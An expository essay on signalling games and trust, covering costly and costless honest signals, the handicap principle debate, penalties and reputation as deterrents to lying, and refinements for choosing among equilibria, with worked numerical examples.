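Suppose two Americans agree that a benign Iran would be 90% likely to sign such an agreement. The first thinks Iran is 50% likely to be benign, and that a hostile Iran would be 20% likely to sign. The second thinks Iran is 20% likely to be benign, and that a hostile Iran would be 80% likely to sign, to escape sanctions. After Iran signs, the first person's probability that Iran is benign rises from 50% to 82%, and the second's rises from 20% to 22%. Their average rises from 35% to 52%, but the gap between them doubles from 30 to 60 percentage points.

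Both of these people follow Bayes' rule, so growing disagreement doesn't by itself prove that anyone is reasoning badly. The bias lies in choosing the likelihood ratio to suit the conclusion. Biased or not, the disagreement is a problem for Kydd's model, in which both sides know what a concession costs each type. A government that wants to reassure a rival has to know how doubters on the other side will explain a concession away. The Heritage Foundation's question about construction units suggests one approach, which is to give up something they can't explain away.

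### Reassurance that starts at home

A benign government may hesitate to concede first because its rival could exploit the concession. Some domestic reforms avoid this problem because their benefits depend much less on what the rival does. If a government frees its political prisoners, a foreign rival can do little to make it regret the decision.

Suppose 60% of a player's first-round payoff is calculated as if the rival cooperated, and only the other 40% depends on the rival's actual choice. Even if the rival is certain to defect, a benign player now gets 1.8*α* by conceding and 1.6*α* by refusing, so it concedes however high the stakes are and however little it trusts the rival. A hostile player still loses *α* by conceding. The size of the concession therefore has a lower limit but no upper limit. With the payoffs in the table, the upper limit disappears once more than half of the payoff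 is independent of the rival's choice.

Gorbachev's first steps were of this kind. In 1986 he let the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov return from internal exile, and over the next two years the government gave exit visas to many more Soviet Jews and allowed a much freer press. The American secretary of state, George Shultz, later wrote that Sakharov's release had impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest critics. These reforms began before the INF Treaty, so the treaty may have depended on trust they had already created.

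A domestic reform is evidence about foreign policy only if governments that want it also tend to want peace abroad. This link is looser than the one between tanks and invasions. Suppose 80% of benign governments would make a certain reform and 30% of hostile ones would too. Making the reform then raises the probability that a government is benign from 0.1 to 0.23, which is still below the threshold of one half. But an arms concession now separates the two types at stakes from 0.46 to 0.84, instead of from 0.2 to 0.25, so a suitable concession is much easier to find.

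Even an illiberal reform can reassure a rival. When the Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser cracked down on his country's Communists in 1958, American officials became more willing to work with him, because the crackdown suggested that he would not side with Moscow.

### Private messages that may leak

Governments also reassure each other in private, and others may find out. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models two groups that keep meeting over generations. In each period, an older member of one group meets a younger member of the other, and each chooses peace or conflict. Some groups are bad and always choose conflict. Members of normal groups prefer peace if they are confident enough that the other side will choose it. Older members remember only whether the opponent they met in their youth seemed to choose conflict, and this memory is sometimes wrong.

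Before the choice, the older person can send a costly private reassurance. In the equilibrium that Gyarmathy and Lukyanov describe, normal people send it only after an alarming experience, and then only some of the time. Bad people send it too, just often enough to leave the receiver undecided between peace and conflict. Such messages prevent some conflicts from starting but don't shorten those that have begun. A conflict ends only when a young person mistakes a hostile act for a peaceful one. If this happens one time in ten, a conflict lasts ten periods on average.

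The result is weak for low-cost messages. In this equilibrium, the sender chooses conflict after sending such a message, and a receiver who expected that would have no reason to choose peace. The argument is sounder for costlier messages, after which a normal sender chooses peace.

There may also be a small chance that a message and its outcome leak. If peace followed, later generations may take it as proof that reconciliation works, and normal groups then keep the peace permanently. If conflict followed, later generations may stop believing any reassurance, and the conflict becomes permanent. Conflict can follow a reassurance even between two normal groups, because an undecided receiver sometimes chooses it. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore recommend public pledges where one visible success would persuade the public on both sides, and private channels elsewhere.

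## Whether honest parties must pay to be believed

Gorbachev gave up missiles to reassure his rival, and able applicants in Spence's model bear the cost of an education. A taxi passenger who gives the dispatcher a home address loses nothing, yet the address is convincing because it would put a robber at risk. The term "costly signal" covers all three, but it does not distinguish the honest sender's cost from the cost a dishonest sender would face for copying the signal. Only the cost of copying deters imitators. The honest sender's cost matters only for the participation condition, which is easiest to meet when that cost is zero. Biologists have nevertheless argued for fifty years about whether an honest sender must bear a cost.

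### The handicap principle

Darwin thought ornaments such as the peacock's tail evolved because they attracted females, despite harming survival. In 1975 Zahavi proposed that females prefer these ornaments because of that harm. A peacock that has survived with a huge tail has passed a test, so a peahen who chooses him can be confident of his quality. Zahavi called this the *handicap principle*.

In this first version, all males carry the same burden and only the strong survive it. But peacocks' tails differ in size. Fraser (2011) explains in *Costly signalling theories* that Zahavi revised the idea in 1977, so that each male grows the tail his condition allows. Penn and Számadó (2019) write in *The Handicap Principle* that he also came to believe that signals must be wasteful and that the principle applied to every kind of communication.

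The idea was controversial until 1990, when the biologist Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that seemed to confirm it. A male of quality *q*, a number between 0 and 1, chooses a level of advertising *a*. He survives with probability *q^a*, so advertising is more dangerous for weaker males. Females respond to the advertising with a level of interest *p*, and his mating success is *p^r*, where *r* is a constant. His fitness is *p^r* × *q^a*.

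Suppose *r* is 0.3, quality *q* runs from 0.2 to 0.8, and a female does best by setting *p* equal to a male's quality. In an honest equilibrium, a small increase in advertising *a* must raise mating success by the same proportion as it lowers survival. This gives *a* = 0.3 × ln(ln 0.2/ln *q*), so males of the lowest quality do not advertise.

| Male | Advertising | Chance of survival | Mating success | Fitness |
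|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 0.5, honest | 0.25 | 84% | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Quality 0.5, copying a male of quality 0.8 | 0.59 | 66% | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Quality 0.8, honest | 0.59 | 88% | 0.94 | 0.82 |

The strong male gives up 12 percentage points of survival to advertise honestly. The weaker male doesn't copy him because copying would reduce his own survival by a further 18 points, which is more than the extra mating is worth. Grafen concluded that any trait that signals quality must be a handicap, but the weaker male would be deterred just as well if the strong male gave up no survival.

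### Honest signals that cost nothing

*Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) proves that honest senders need to pay almost nothing. In its simplest example, a sender can claim any quality up to their true one for free, but a claim above it is fatal. Everyone wants to seem as good as possible, so everyone claims exactly their true quality, and receivers can believe every claim even though it cost nothing to make.

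Signals can be credible even when senders are able to exaggerate. Suppose each extra point of perceived quality is worth 1 to the sender, and each point of exaggeration carries a penalty of 2. A sender who overstates by 10 points gains 10 and loses 20, so nobody does it.

The cost can also start below the truth and rise gradually. Let *x* be the sender's true quality and *m* the claim, and suppose the cost starts *w* points below the truth and from there equals (*m* − *x* + *w*)²/(2*w*). At *m* = *x*, the marginal cost of a higher claim reaches 1 per point, which equals the gain, so the sender stops there, having paid *w*/2. That is 5 if the cost starts 10 points below the truth, and 0.05 if it starts a tenth of a point below. Senders stay honest because of how steeply the cost rises at the truth, and the amount they have paid by that point can be as small as we like.

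Lachmann and colleagues found an equilibrium of this kind for a version of Grafen's model, in which the signalling cost to honest males is less than 0.01. The cost is higher in Grafen's equilibrium only because he assumed that survival takes the form *q^a*. In *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, Bergstrom and Lachmann had already found free honest signals in a simpler setting, a standard model of communication between relatives. These signals left everyone better off than the costly ones studied earlier.

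Whether such cost functions exist in nature depends on whether anyone can check the signal. Male sparrows with larger black bibs tend to win contests. A bib takes few resources to grow, but a rival can test the male by starting a fight, and other sparrows attack birds whose bibs overstate their strength. Biologists still dispute some of this evidence. A peahen can't test a male's genes before mating, and by the time her chicks reveal them it is too late to punish him. Lachmann and colleagues therefore expect cheap signals where the two sides' interests coincide or where receivers can check the claim. They expect people to use costly signals in one-time dealings, for claims that nobody can verify, and when the gain from deception exceeds the likely punishment.

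People also punish selectively, so the penalty falls where it is needed, on overstatement, and rises quickly with the size of the exaggeration. If a used car does 20 miles to the gallon and the dealer says 30, the buyer may sue or tell everyone. If the dealer says 10, the buyer is unlikely to mind, although that statement is just as false.

Punishing false signals has another advantage over relying on signals that are hard to produce. Senders benefit from finding easier ways to produce a signal, as freelancers did when ChatGPT began to write their proposals, but they can't reduce a penalty that other people impose. However, receivers can punish honest senders by mistake. If sparrows often misread each other's bibs, honest birds get into damaging fights too.

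### Costs or trade-offs

Penn and Számadó argued that Grafen had misinterpreted his own model. The males in it waste nothing, because each advertises at the level that maximises his fitness, just as animals divide their effort between surviving and breeding. The model therefore supports Zahavi's 1977 proposal that males adjust their signals to their condition, but not the claim that signals are honest because they are costly. Penn and Számadó think loose terminology helped to hide the difference. Biologists had used "handicap" for any sexual ornament that reduces survival, for a signal that costs more than it needs to, and for a signal whose cost makes it honest.

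Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, worked out the general form of the cost function that can support an honest equilibrium. In the simplest case, it includes an amount that a sender of a given quality gains or loses whatever signal it sends. This amount can't affect the choice of signal, so it can take any value. An honest signal may therefore have a cost, have no cost, or even benefit the sender before anyone responds to it. Számadó and colleagues trace the positive costs in earlier models to the added assumptions that a stronger signal always costs more and that the weakest senders send no signal and incur no cost.

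Honest signals can have a negative cost simply because signallers receive a benefit that doesn't depend on what they claim. If everyone of quality 60 received a gift of 5 whatever they claimed, they would still claim 60, and their signal would have a cost of −5. Lachmann and colleagues measure a signal's cost against the cost of not signalling, so the gift cancels out.

The peacock now seems a poor example of a handicap. Számadó and colleagues cite studies in which the train did not hinder movement and males with longer trains took off faster. Researchers who found no cost have often suggested that some other cost might turn up. But finding one would not explain why the signal is honest. That requires finding out what exaggeration would cost, for example by altering the signal and observing what happens to the animal.

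Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, want biologists to replace the term "costly signalling" with *trade-offs*, situations in which more of one thing means less of another. They argue that a cost deters senders only when they weigh it against a gain, so the theory might as well be called "beneficial signalling". They also use trade-offs to explain deception. If an edible butterfly faces the same trade-off as a toxic one in producing a warning pattern, both can produce it. In the terms used here, the two types pool because they have the same costs and gains.

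### An experiment with nine sets of costs

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) tested the two ideas on 196 students in Budapest. In each round, a sender of high or low quality chose between two neutral signals, such as a circle and a pair of brackets. A receiver who saw only the signal then decided whether to hand over a resource. A sender who got the resource earned 1,200 forints, and the receiver earned the same for giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one. Players changed partners and roles every round for 20 rounds.

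The experimenters varied how much more one signal cost than the other. Anyone who stands to gain 1,200 should be willing to pay an extra 200 but not an extra 1,500. The types should therefore separate only if the extra cost is 1,500 for low-quality senders and 200 for high-quality ones.

| Extra cost of the dearer signal | Signals that matched the sender's quality | Receivers who acted on the signal | Correct decisions by receivers |
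|---|---|---|---|
| None for either type | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| 1,500 for both types | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| 1,500 for low quality, 200 for high quality | 71% | 66% | 58% |

Within each row, the experimenters also varied whether the more expensive signal left a high-quality sender 100 forints poorer, no richer or poorer, or 100 forints richer. The handicap principle, as Számadó and colleagues interpret it, predicts honesty only when the signal leaves the sender poorer. But the share of honest signals was 60%, 57% and 59% in the three cases, and the differences were not statistically significant.

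This is good evidence that the sender's overall gain or loss matters little, but weaker evidence that honesty can be free. In all three versions of the bottom row, a high-quality sender gave up 200 forints by choosing the more expensive signal, because when that signal paid 100, the other paid 300. A version in which high-quality senders gave up nothing and low-quality senders gave up 1,500 would have tested Lachmann and colleagues' result more directly.

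The types did not fully separate. In the last rounds with different extra costs, about 65% of high-quality senders and fewer than 10% of low-quality ones chose the more expensive signal, a likelihood ratio above 6. Receivers were right 58% of the time, but would have been right 71% of the time if they had always acted on the signal. Some high-quality senders chose the more expensive signal even when it cost 1,500 and they could win only 1,200. Everyone played both roles, so players may have tried to keep the signals honest for the benefit of the group.

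### Whether punishment counts as a signalling cost

Defenders of costly signalling reply that these results fit their theory. Fraser argues that the theory has always essentially required a signal to cost a dishonest sender more than an honest one, and that the example of the fatal exaggeration meets this condition perfectly, since lying is fatal while honest signalling has no cost. Fraser finds it confusing that Lachmann and colleagues presented the example as a problem for the theory.

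Fraser argued mainly against two influential surveys of animal communication, one by John Maynard Smith and David Harper and the other by William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki. Neither pair counted a signal as costly if only the punishment of cheats keeps it honest. They pointed out that honest senders then need not bear a cost, and that the punishment itself needs explaining, since punishing a cheat takes time and effort and may be dangerous.

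Fraser replies that both surveys already count other costs that depend on what another animal does. They accept, for example, that the risk of attracting predators can keep a signal honest, even though hunting is costly for the predator too and so also needs explaining. By the same reasoning, the cost of being punished should count even though we need to explain why punishers punish. Fraser suggests dividing costs into *intrinsic* ones, such as the energy needed to grow a tail, and *imposed* ones, which depend on how others respond.

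Fraser also doubts that ease of checking decides which kind of cost a signal has. A gazelle that leaps into the air when it sees a predator seems to spend energy to show its fitness, although the predator could test that fitness by chasing it. Chicks call loudly for food, and their parents can't easily check how hungry they are, yet the main cost of calling may come from predators that hear it. As Fraser says, the facts in both cases are disputed.

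Both sides now agree that honesty depends on what imitation would cost, so much of the remaining dispute is about words. The wording still matters, because someone who thinks honesty requires sacrifice will distrust a claim that cost its maker nothing, even if a lie would have ruined them. The opposite mistake is to take any sacrifice as proof of honesty. Cronk, in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*, warns anthropologists that some honest signals cost little and that some of the costs senders bear have nothing to do with honesty.

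### How large a penalty must be

A penalty for false statements must be large enough to deter dishonest people, but not so large that it deters honest people who fear a wrongful verdict. Suppose a trustee in the trust game can say "I have never cheated a partner", which is true of honest trustees and false of dishonest ones. Under a *conditional penalty*, someone may check this later, and the trustee loses an amount *F* if the checker judges it false. Let *d* be the probability that the checker catches a dishonest trustee, and *e* the probability that the checker wrongly condemns an honest one.

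A dishonest trustee who makes the statement can expect to lose *dF*, and stays silent if that is more than the gain from winning trust. An honest trustee can expect to lose *eF*, and speaks if that is less than the gain. The penalty therefore separates the types if

(dishonest gain)/*d* < *F* < (honest gain)/*e*.

Some value of *F* satisfies both conditions only if

*d*/*e* > (dishonest gain)/(honest gain).

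The ratio *d*/*e* is the likelihood ratio of a guilty verdict. With the trust game's gains of 15 for a liar and 5 for an honest trustee, the checker must be more than three times as likely to condemn a liar as an honest person. If *d* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.05, any penalty between 30 and 100 will deter liars without deterring honest trustees. With a penalty of 40, a liar loses 20 on average and an honest trustee loses 2.

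| Chance of catching a liar (*d*) | Chance of condemning an honest trustee (*e*) | Penalties that separate the types | Honest trustee's average loss at the smallest such penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | above 30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 30 to 100 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 30 to 50 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | none | – |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 150 to 500 | 1.5 |

The top row is the case described by Lachmann and colleagues, in which honest trustees pay nothing. As the checker makes more mistakes, honest trustees pay more, until no penalty works. Raising the penalty can't make up for a poor check, because it deters honest trustees before dishonest ones. A certificate that costs everyone the same is the extreme case, in which *d* and *e* are both 1.

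The bottom row shows that a check that rarely catches anyone can still work if it almost never condemns the honest. But the penalty must be five times as large, and the trustee must have that much to lose. A nominal penalty of 150 will not deter someone who can lose no more than 100.

A penalty for abusing trust, rather than for making a false statement about the past, can also change what dishonest trustees do. With *d* at 0.5 and *e* at 0.05, a dishonest trustee does better by honouring trust once *F* is above about 22, because 10 − 0.05*F* is then more than 20 − 0.5*F*. The truster can then safely trust anyone who accepts the penalty, even though both types will accept it.

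### Reputation as the penalty

Somebody has to penalize cheats, and in a market the easiest way is for buyers to stop buying from them or pay them less. Buyers lose little by doing this, but it hurts only sellers with a good reputation to lose. Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, studied the effects of reputation in 960,029 eBay listings of Pokémon cards by 60,386 sellers. The price of a card depends on its condition, which buyers can't inspect online. Sellers can pay an outside company to grade the card, describe it themselves as "near mint" or "gem mint" for free, or make no claim. They chose outside grading in 4% of the listings and their own description in 33%.

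In Kido and Ohtsubo's model, a seller who makes a false claim gets bad feedback and loses future income, and sellers with better reputations have more to lose. Honest sellers lose nothing, so *e* is zero. Suppose three in ten cards are good and the rest are worthless. Without a claim, a card that would be worth $100 in good condition sells for $30. If buyers believe every description, a false one earns the seller an extra $70. A seller who would lose more than $70 from bad feedback has no reason to lie, so buyers can believe the description.

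If a seller would lose $70 by lying, buyers can fully trust the seller's descriptions of cards worth up to $100. Above that, some sellers of bad cards lie. If a good card is worth $120, for example, a buyer should think there is an 88% chance that a card described as good really is. If outside grading costs $21, this seller will prefer it for good cards worth more than $130. A new seller with no reputation to lose can't make any free claim credible, and does best to pay for grading on good cards worth more than $30.

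The listings broadly fit this pattern. Sellers with better reputations described more cards themselves and sent fewer for outside grading. Outside grading was more common for valuable cards, and the card value at which it replaced sellers' own descriptions rose with the seller's reputation. Reputation had almost no effect on asking prices when the seller made no claim. Among self-graded cards that sold, a reputation score one point higher went with a price about 8% higher.

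It also went with a price about 7% lower for cards graded by the outside company, which the model doesn't explain. Kido and Ohtsubo suggest that established sellers accept lower margins on these cards to sell more of them. Their data include sellers' claims and the prices buyers paid, but not the true condition of the cards, so they show which claims buyers valued but not how many were honest. The data also come from a single period, so Kido and Ohtsubo could not follow sellers as they gained or lost a reputation.

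An honest seller with a good reputation therefore pays nothing at the time of the claim, but building that reputation takes many honest sales. In the model, sellers who start with little reputation and have no access to outside grading are tempted to lie so often that their reputation never recovers. Sellers of good cards can avoid this by paying for grading at first, until buyers trust their word.

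### How much the honest lose when they do pay

When nobody can punish a false claim, honest senders may have to pay to be believed, as they do in Spence's model. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) calculates what share of their gain senders lose this way. It considers a whole range of types instead of two, and an equilibrium in which each type sends a different signal.

In the textbook example, being taken for type *t* is worth *t*, and each unit of the signal costs a sender of type *t* 1/*t*. Let *A*(*t*) be the signal that type *t* sends. A sender who signals slightly more is taken for a slightly better type, and in equilibrium the extra cost must equal the extra reward, so *A*′(*t*)/*t* = 1. The lowest type sends nothing, so *A*(*t*) = *t*²/2, which costs the sender *t*/2. Every sender therefore spends half of what being recognised is worth.

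The general result uses two percentages. The first, *β*, is the percentage by which the reward grows when receivers think the sender's type is 1% higher. The other, *σ*, is the percentage by which the cost of any given signal falls when the sender's true type is 1% higher. If both are the same for all types, the share of the gain that honest senders lose is

*β*/(*β* + *σ*).

In the textbook example, *β* and *σ* are both 1, so better types lose half. If they had a larger cost advantage, with *σ* equal to 3 and *β* still 1, they would lose a quarter. If the reward rose more steeply, with *β* equal to 3 and *σ* equal to 1, they would lose three quarters.

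In the formula, the share of the reward lost to signalling doesn't depend on the size of the reward or the difficulty of the signal. If the prize doubles, so does the effort put into winning it. Making an examination harder doesn't reduce the waste, because candidates do less of it but those who want to stand out still need as much effort as before. More competition for a prize increases the waste. When *N* candidates compete for one prize, their types are spread evenly and *σ* is 1, the share lost is (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is half with two candidates and 90% with ten.

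Frankel and Kartik assume that a signal's cost for one type is a fixed multiple of its cost for another. This excludes costs that fall only on lies, so their result is compatible with honest signals being free. In the table of penalties, one checker condemned half the liars and one in twenty honest trustees. The smallest penalty that worked with that checker cost honest trustees 1.5 out of a gain of 5, or 30%. A checker that made no mistakes would have cost them nothing.

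Losing half the gain to signalling can still be worthwhile if the information is useful to others. Frankel and Kartik consider employers who compete for workers and invest more in those they think are able. If *β* is 2 and *σ* is 2, signalling makes workers better off on average only if the standard deviation of ability is greater than its mean. When abilities vary less, workers would do better if nobody signalled and employers treated them all alike.

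## Which equilibrium occurs when several are possible

A signal that meets the participation and imitation conditions can separate honest trustees from dishonest ones, but people may still not use it. In the signalling trust game, honest trustees expect three rounds with the truster and dishonest ones expect one, so any signal costing between 15 and 25 meets both conditions. Suppose a quarter of trustees are honest, nobody signals and trusters trust nobody, so everyone gets 5. An honest trustee who spent 16 on a signal would gain if the truster took it as proof of honesty. But if trusters think that only dishonest trustees would signal, they will stay out and the honest trustee will lose the 16.

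Bayes' rule allows this belief because neither type ever sends the signal. Any posterior below the trust threshold of 0.375 keeps trusters out.

A pooling equilibrium doesn't require trusters to think ill of the sender. In one of Rasmusen's pooling equilibria, employers believe that an educated worker is as likely to have low ability as high. Education therefore brings no extra pay, so nobody gets one, and everyone earns the average of 3.75. The employers' belief is sensible if the rare educated worker got the education by accident. Similarly, a truster who learns nothing from an unexpected signal keeps a belief of 0.25 and stays out.

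### The intuitive criterion

In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a limit on such beliefs in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). Under their *intuitive criterion*, a receiver who sees an unexpected signal rules out any type that would do worse by sending it than in the equilibrium, even after the most favourable response a sensible receiver could give. If one of the remaining types is then sure to gain from the signal, the equilibrium fails the criterion.

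With a prior of 0.25, the equilibrium without trust fails. Spending 16 would leave a dishonest trustee worse off than doing nothing, even if the truster then trusted them, but an honest trustee could gain from it. A truster who sees a trustee spend 16 should therefore conclude that the trustee is honest and trust them, which gives honest trustees a reason to spend it.

The same reasoning removes wasteful separating equilibria. If honest trustees all spend 20 because trusters expect it, one of them could spend 16 instead, and the truster should still conclude that that trustee is honest. The argument applies to any amount above 15, so the only separating equilibrium left is the one in which honest trustees spend 15.

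With a prior of 0.5, trusters trust everybody without a signal. Honest trustees get 30 and dishonest ones 20, and neither type could gain by spending money on a signal because both are already trusted. The criterion therefore places no limit on what trusters may believe about a trustee who signals, and pooling survives. Separation also survives. If trusters trust only those who spend 15, a trustee who spends 5 could be of either type, because both would gain if spending 5 earned trust. Trusters may then assume that this trustee is dishonest.

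Even a pointless custom can pass the test. Suppose the prior is 0.5 and every trustee spends 9 on a signal because trusters distrust anyone who doesn't. All trustees would be better off without the custom. Either type of trustee would gain by skipping the payment if trusters still trusted them, so the test allows trusters to keep distrusting anyone who skips it.

Cho and Kreps's best-known example shows that the criterion can rule out one pooling equilibrium and leave another. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) also analyses the example. A stranger is surly with probability 0.9 and otherwise a wimp, and a bully wants to fight only wimps. Surly people like beer for breakfast and wimps like quiche, but both care more about avoiding a fight. Suppose everyone eats quiche because the bully would fight a beer drinker. A wimp who eats quiche in peace already has the best possible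 outcome, so only a surly stranger could gain by ordering beer. The bully should therefore leave beer drinkers alone, but then surly strangers would switch to beer, so this equilibrium fails. In the equilibrium that survives, everybody drinks beer.

### Stiglitz's objection

A truster can only trust or stay out, so trustees whom everybody trusts have nothing left to gain. In Spence's model, an employer can always pay a little more, so the criterion has a very different effect.

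Zeng keeps Spence's numbers, in which workers produce 1 or 2 and a unit of education costs low-ability workers 1 and high-ability workers 0.5. Suppose a tenth of workers have low ability, nobody gets an education, and everyone earns the average of 1.9. Now one worker gets 0.15 units of education. An employer would pay at most 2, which, after the cost of education, would leave a low-ability worker with 1.85, less than before, and a high-ability worker with 1.925. So the employer should conclude that the worker has high ability, and the pooling equilibrium fails.

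The argument holds however few low-ability workers there are. If their share is *p*, a high-ability worker can break the pool by choosing any amount of education between *p* and 2*p*. The only outcome that passes is separation with one unit of education, which leaves low-ability workers with 1 and high-ability workers with 1.5. If one worker in a million has low ability, the other 999,999 each spend 0.5 to distinguish themselves from that person.

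*Imperfect Signaling and the Local Credibility Test* (Cai, Riley and Ye, 2006) describes a worse case. Consultants are worth either 100 or 200 to a client, and the signal costs the better ones only very slightly less. To keep imitators out, the better consultants have to spend almost all of their extra 100 on the signal. If one consultant in 100 is the lower type, everybody ends up with about 100 under separation, but could have earned 199 if nobody had signalled.

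Joseph Stiglitz objected to this reasoning, and Cho and Kreps reported the objection in their paper. Suppose employers do conclude that a worker with 0.15 units of education has high ability. All high-ability workers will then get 0.15 units, so anyone without education must have low ability and will earn 1. Low-ability workers would then copy the high-ability workers, since doing so would leave them with 1.85. Employers could then pay only 1.9 to workers with 0.15 units, which would leave a high-ability worker with 1.825. That is less than the 1.9 this worker earned before anyone got education, so there was no reason to get it. The criterion changes employers' belief about educated workers but not their belief about uneducated ones, and the two beliefs can't both be right.

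Cho and Kreps conceded that their criterion was "not completely intuitive".

### Proposals to meet the objection

In Cai and colleagues' test, the receiver considers that several types with similar signals might have switched together, and uses Bayes' rule to estimate the group's average quality. When low types are rare, both types would gain by moving together to almost no education, so separation fails the test. If the signal costs the better consultants half as much as the others, separation passes only when at least half of consultants are of the lower type. Pooling also fails, for the same reason as under the intuitive criterion, so no equilibrium passes in the cases that prompted the objection. Cai and colleagues take this to mean that their test at least doesn't rule out pooling in favour of an unreasonable separation.

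Zeng compares whole equilibria instead. Since the sender moves first, the receiver expects each type to act according to the equilibrium that gives it the higher payoff. If at most half of workers have low ability, pooling without education pays everybody at least 1.5, so high-ability workers have no reason to leave it. Employers should then assume that workers of both types go without education. If more than half have low ability, high-ability workers do better by separating. Zeng calls the equilibrium selected this way the most *persuasive* and proves that, in games like Spence's, it is the one with the highest payoff for the highest type.

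Middle types may have to follow the highest type into education even when they would prefer that nobody got any. Suppose 35% of workers produce 1, 20% produce 2 and 45% produce 3. If nobody gets an education, everyone earns 2.1. If the middle and best workers both get enough education to keep out the lowest type, the best end up with 2.13 after the cost of education and the middle with 1.85. But once the best workers have left the uneducated pool, it pays only 1.36, so the middle workers leave too.

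In the trust game, Zeng's rule selects separation at a prior of 0.25, where separation raises honest trustees' payoff from 5 to 15. It selects pooling at a prior of 0.5, where separation would cut their payoff from 30 to 15. The rule also excludes the custom of spending 9.

The rule has gaps too. Zeng gives an example in which one signal could identify either of two types, depending on which of them uses it. Each of the two resulting equilibria is more persuasive than the other, so the rule can't choose between them. Zeng suggests that people might then settle on the equilibrium in which nobody uses the signal, although the rule ranks it last. The rule also can't select the most informative equilibrium in Crawford and Sobel's model of vague claims.

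### A case in which the criterion selects pooling

*Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies a market for loans and finds the opposite of the result in Spence's model. A borrower offers an interest rate, an investor decides how much to lend, and the borrower repays or defaults. If the borrower defaults, a court gives the borrower's assets to the investor. Borrowers with few assets have more reason to default, and investors can't tell which borrowers these are.

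In Li's example, an investor who is sure of repayment lends an amount equal to the interest rate, so 0.3 at 30%. A borrower who repays gains the amount lent minus the interest, which is 0.21 at 30% and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at 50%. Suppose weak borrowers have assets of 0.39 and strong ones 0.8. A weak borrower can credibly offer at most 30%, which requires a repayment of 0.39. A strong borrower could credibly offer 50%, which requires a repayment of 0.75. But a weak borrower would copy that offer, borrow 0.5, default and gain 0.61, so the two types can't separate.

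Now suppose one borrower in 100 is weak. In one equilibrium everybody offers 50%, the strong repay and the weak default. Investors allow for the defaults and lend 0.485. The strong borrowers gain 0.24, the weak ones 0.58 and investors 0.12. This equilibrium fails the intuitive criterion because a strong borrower could offer 48% instead. An investor confident of repayment would lend 0.48, raising the strong borrower's gain to 0.25. A weak borrower would lose by making this offer, because the loan is slightly smaller and a lower interest rate doesn't help someone who won't pay it. The investor should therefore conclude that whoever offers 48% will repay.

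Li proves that the only remaining equilibrium is pooling on the terms a weak borrower would get if everyone knew its assets. All borrowers offer 30%, repay and gain 0.21. A strong borrower can't do better by offering more, because a weak one would gain at least as much from the same offer and investors can attribute that offer to a weak borrower. The result holds for any share of weak borrowers. In the example where one borrower in 100 is weak, both kinds of borrower and the investors are worse off than when everyone offered 50%, and the investors gain only 0.045. This looks like Stiglitz's objection, except that here the criterion gives too much weight to rare bad types by selecting pooling.

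Li concludes that disclosure before the loan helps only if it rules out the weakest type. If a credit rating put borrowers into bands, each borrower would get the terms that suit the weakest borrower in their band.

### What each equilibrium is worth

We can compare equilibria in the trust game by adding the average payoffs of the truster and the trustee. The table assumes that honest trustees spend 15 in a separating equilibrium.

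| Prior | Equilibrium | Truster's average | Honest trustee | Dishonest trustee | Average total per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Pooling, nobody trusted | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.25 | Separation | 11.25 | 15 | 5 | 18.75 |
| 0.5 | Pooling, everybody trusted | 10 | 30 | 20 | 35 |
| 0.5 | Separation | 17.5 | 15 | 5 | 27.5 |

At the lower prior, separation makes trusters and honest trustees better off and harms nobody. At the higher prior, only trusters prefer it. Honest trustees do better when they pool with the cheats, because trusters are already confident enough to act and proof would add little. So where trust is common, someone who declines to prove their honesty may simply be avoiding the cost of proving it.

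The totals at the higher prior differ by 7.5 because half of the trustees spend 15 each on signals. Keeping cheats out adds nothing to the total, because a cheat gains exactly the 15 that the truster loses. Przepiorka and Diekmann state that pooling always yields more in total when the prior is above the trust threshold. This is true of their payoffs but not of every trust game. If the truster lost 105 when cheated and the cheat still gained 15, the threshold would rise to 0.81. At a prior of 0.82, separation would then yield 38.7 per pair and pooling 34.8.

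In the Oxford experiment, introducing cards lowered the average total per pair from 16.2 to 13.5 at the lower prior and from 26.6 to 20.2 at the higher one. The fall at the lower prior differs from the table because trusters at that prior already trusted about a third of the time without cards.

### When the only signal is too cheap

Suppose the prior is 0.25 and the only signal costs 9. Being trusted is worth 15 to a dishonest trustee, so the signal can't separate the types. It can still support a partial pooling equilibrium.

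In a group of 36 trustees, nine are honest and 27 are dishonest. For some of the dishonest trustees to copy the signal while others abstain, both choices must pay them the same, as in the earlier example of partial pooling. Copying costs 9 and brings 15 when it works, so trusters must trust 60% of those who send the signal.

Trusters will do this only if trusting and staying out are equally good, which happens when 37.5% of senders are honest. With nine honest senders there must be 24 senders, so 15 of the 27 dishonest trustees (five in nine) imitate the honest ones. Trusters and dishonest trustees still average 5 each. Honest trustees average 5 + 0.6 × 25 − 9 = 11, and the average total per pair is 11.5, compared with 10 when nobody signals.

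Raising the price of the signal doesn't change how many people imitate, but it benefits honest trustees, even though they pay it. At a price of 3, there would still be 15 imitators, and trusters would trust only 20% of senders, because dishonest trustees would need less reward to imitate. Honest trustees would then get 7. At a price of 12, trusters would trust 80% of senders and honest trustees would get 13.

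If a signal costing 16 became available, an honest trustee could get 14 by sending it and a dishonest one at most 4, so the intuitive criterion would rule out the mixture. If the only available signal costs 9, the mixture survives, but so does the equilibrium in which trusters ignore the signal and nobody sends it. That equilibrium survives because both types could gain from sending a signal that costs 9, so a truster who unexpectedly sees one may still suspect a cheat.

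### Which equilibria people might learn

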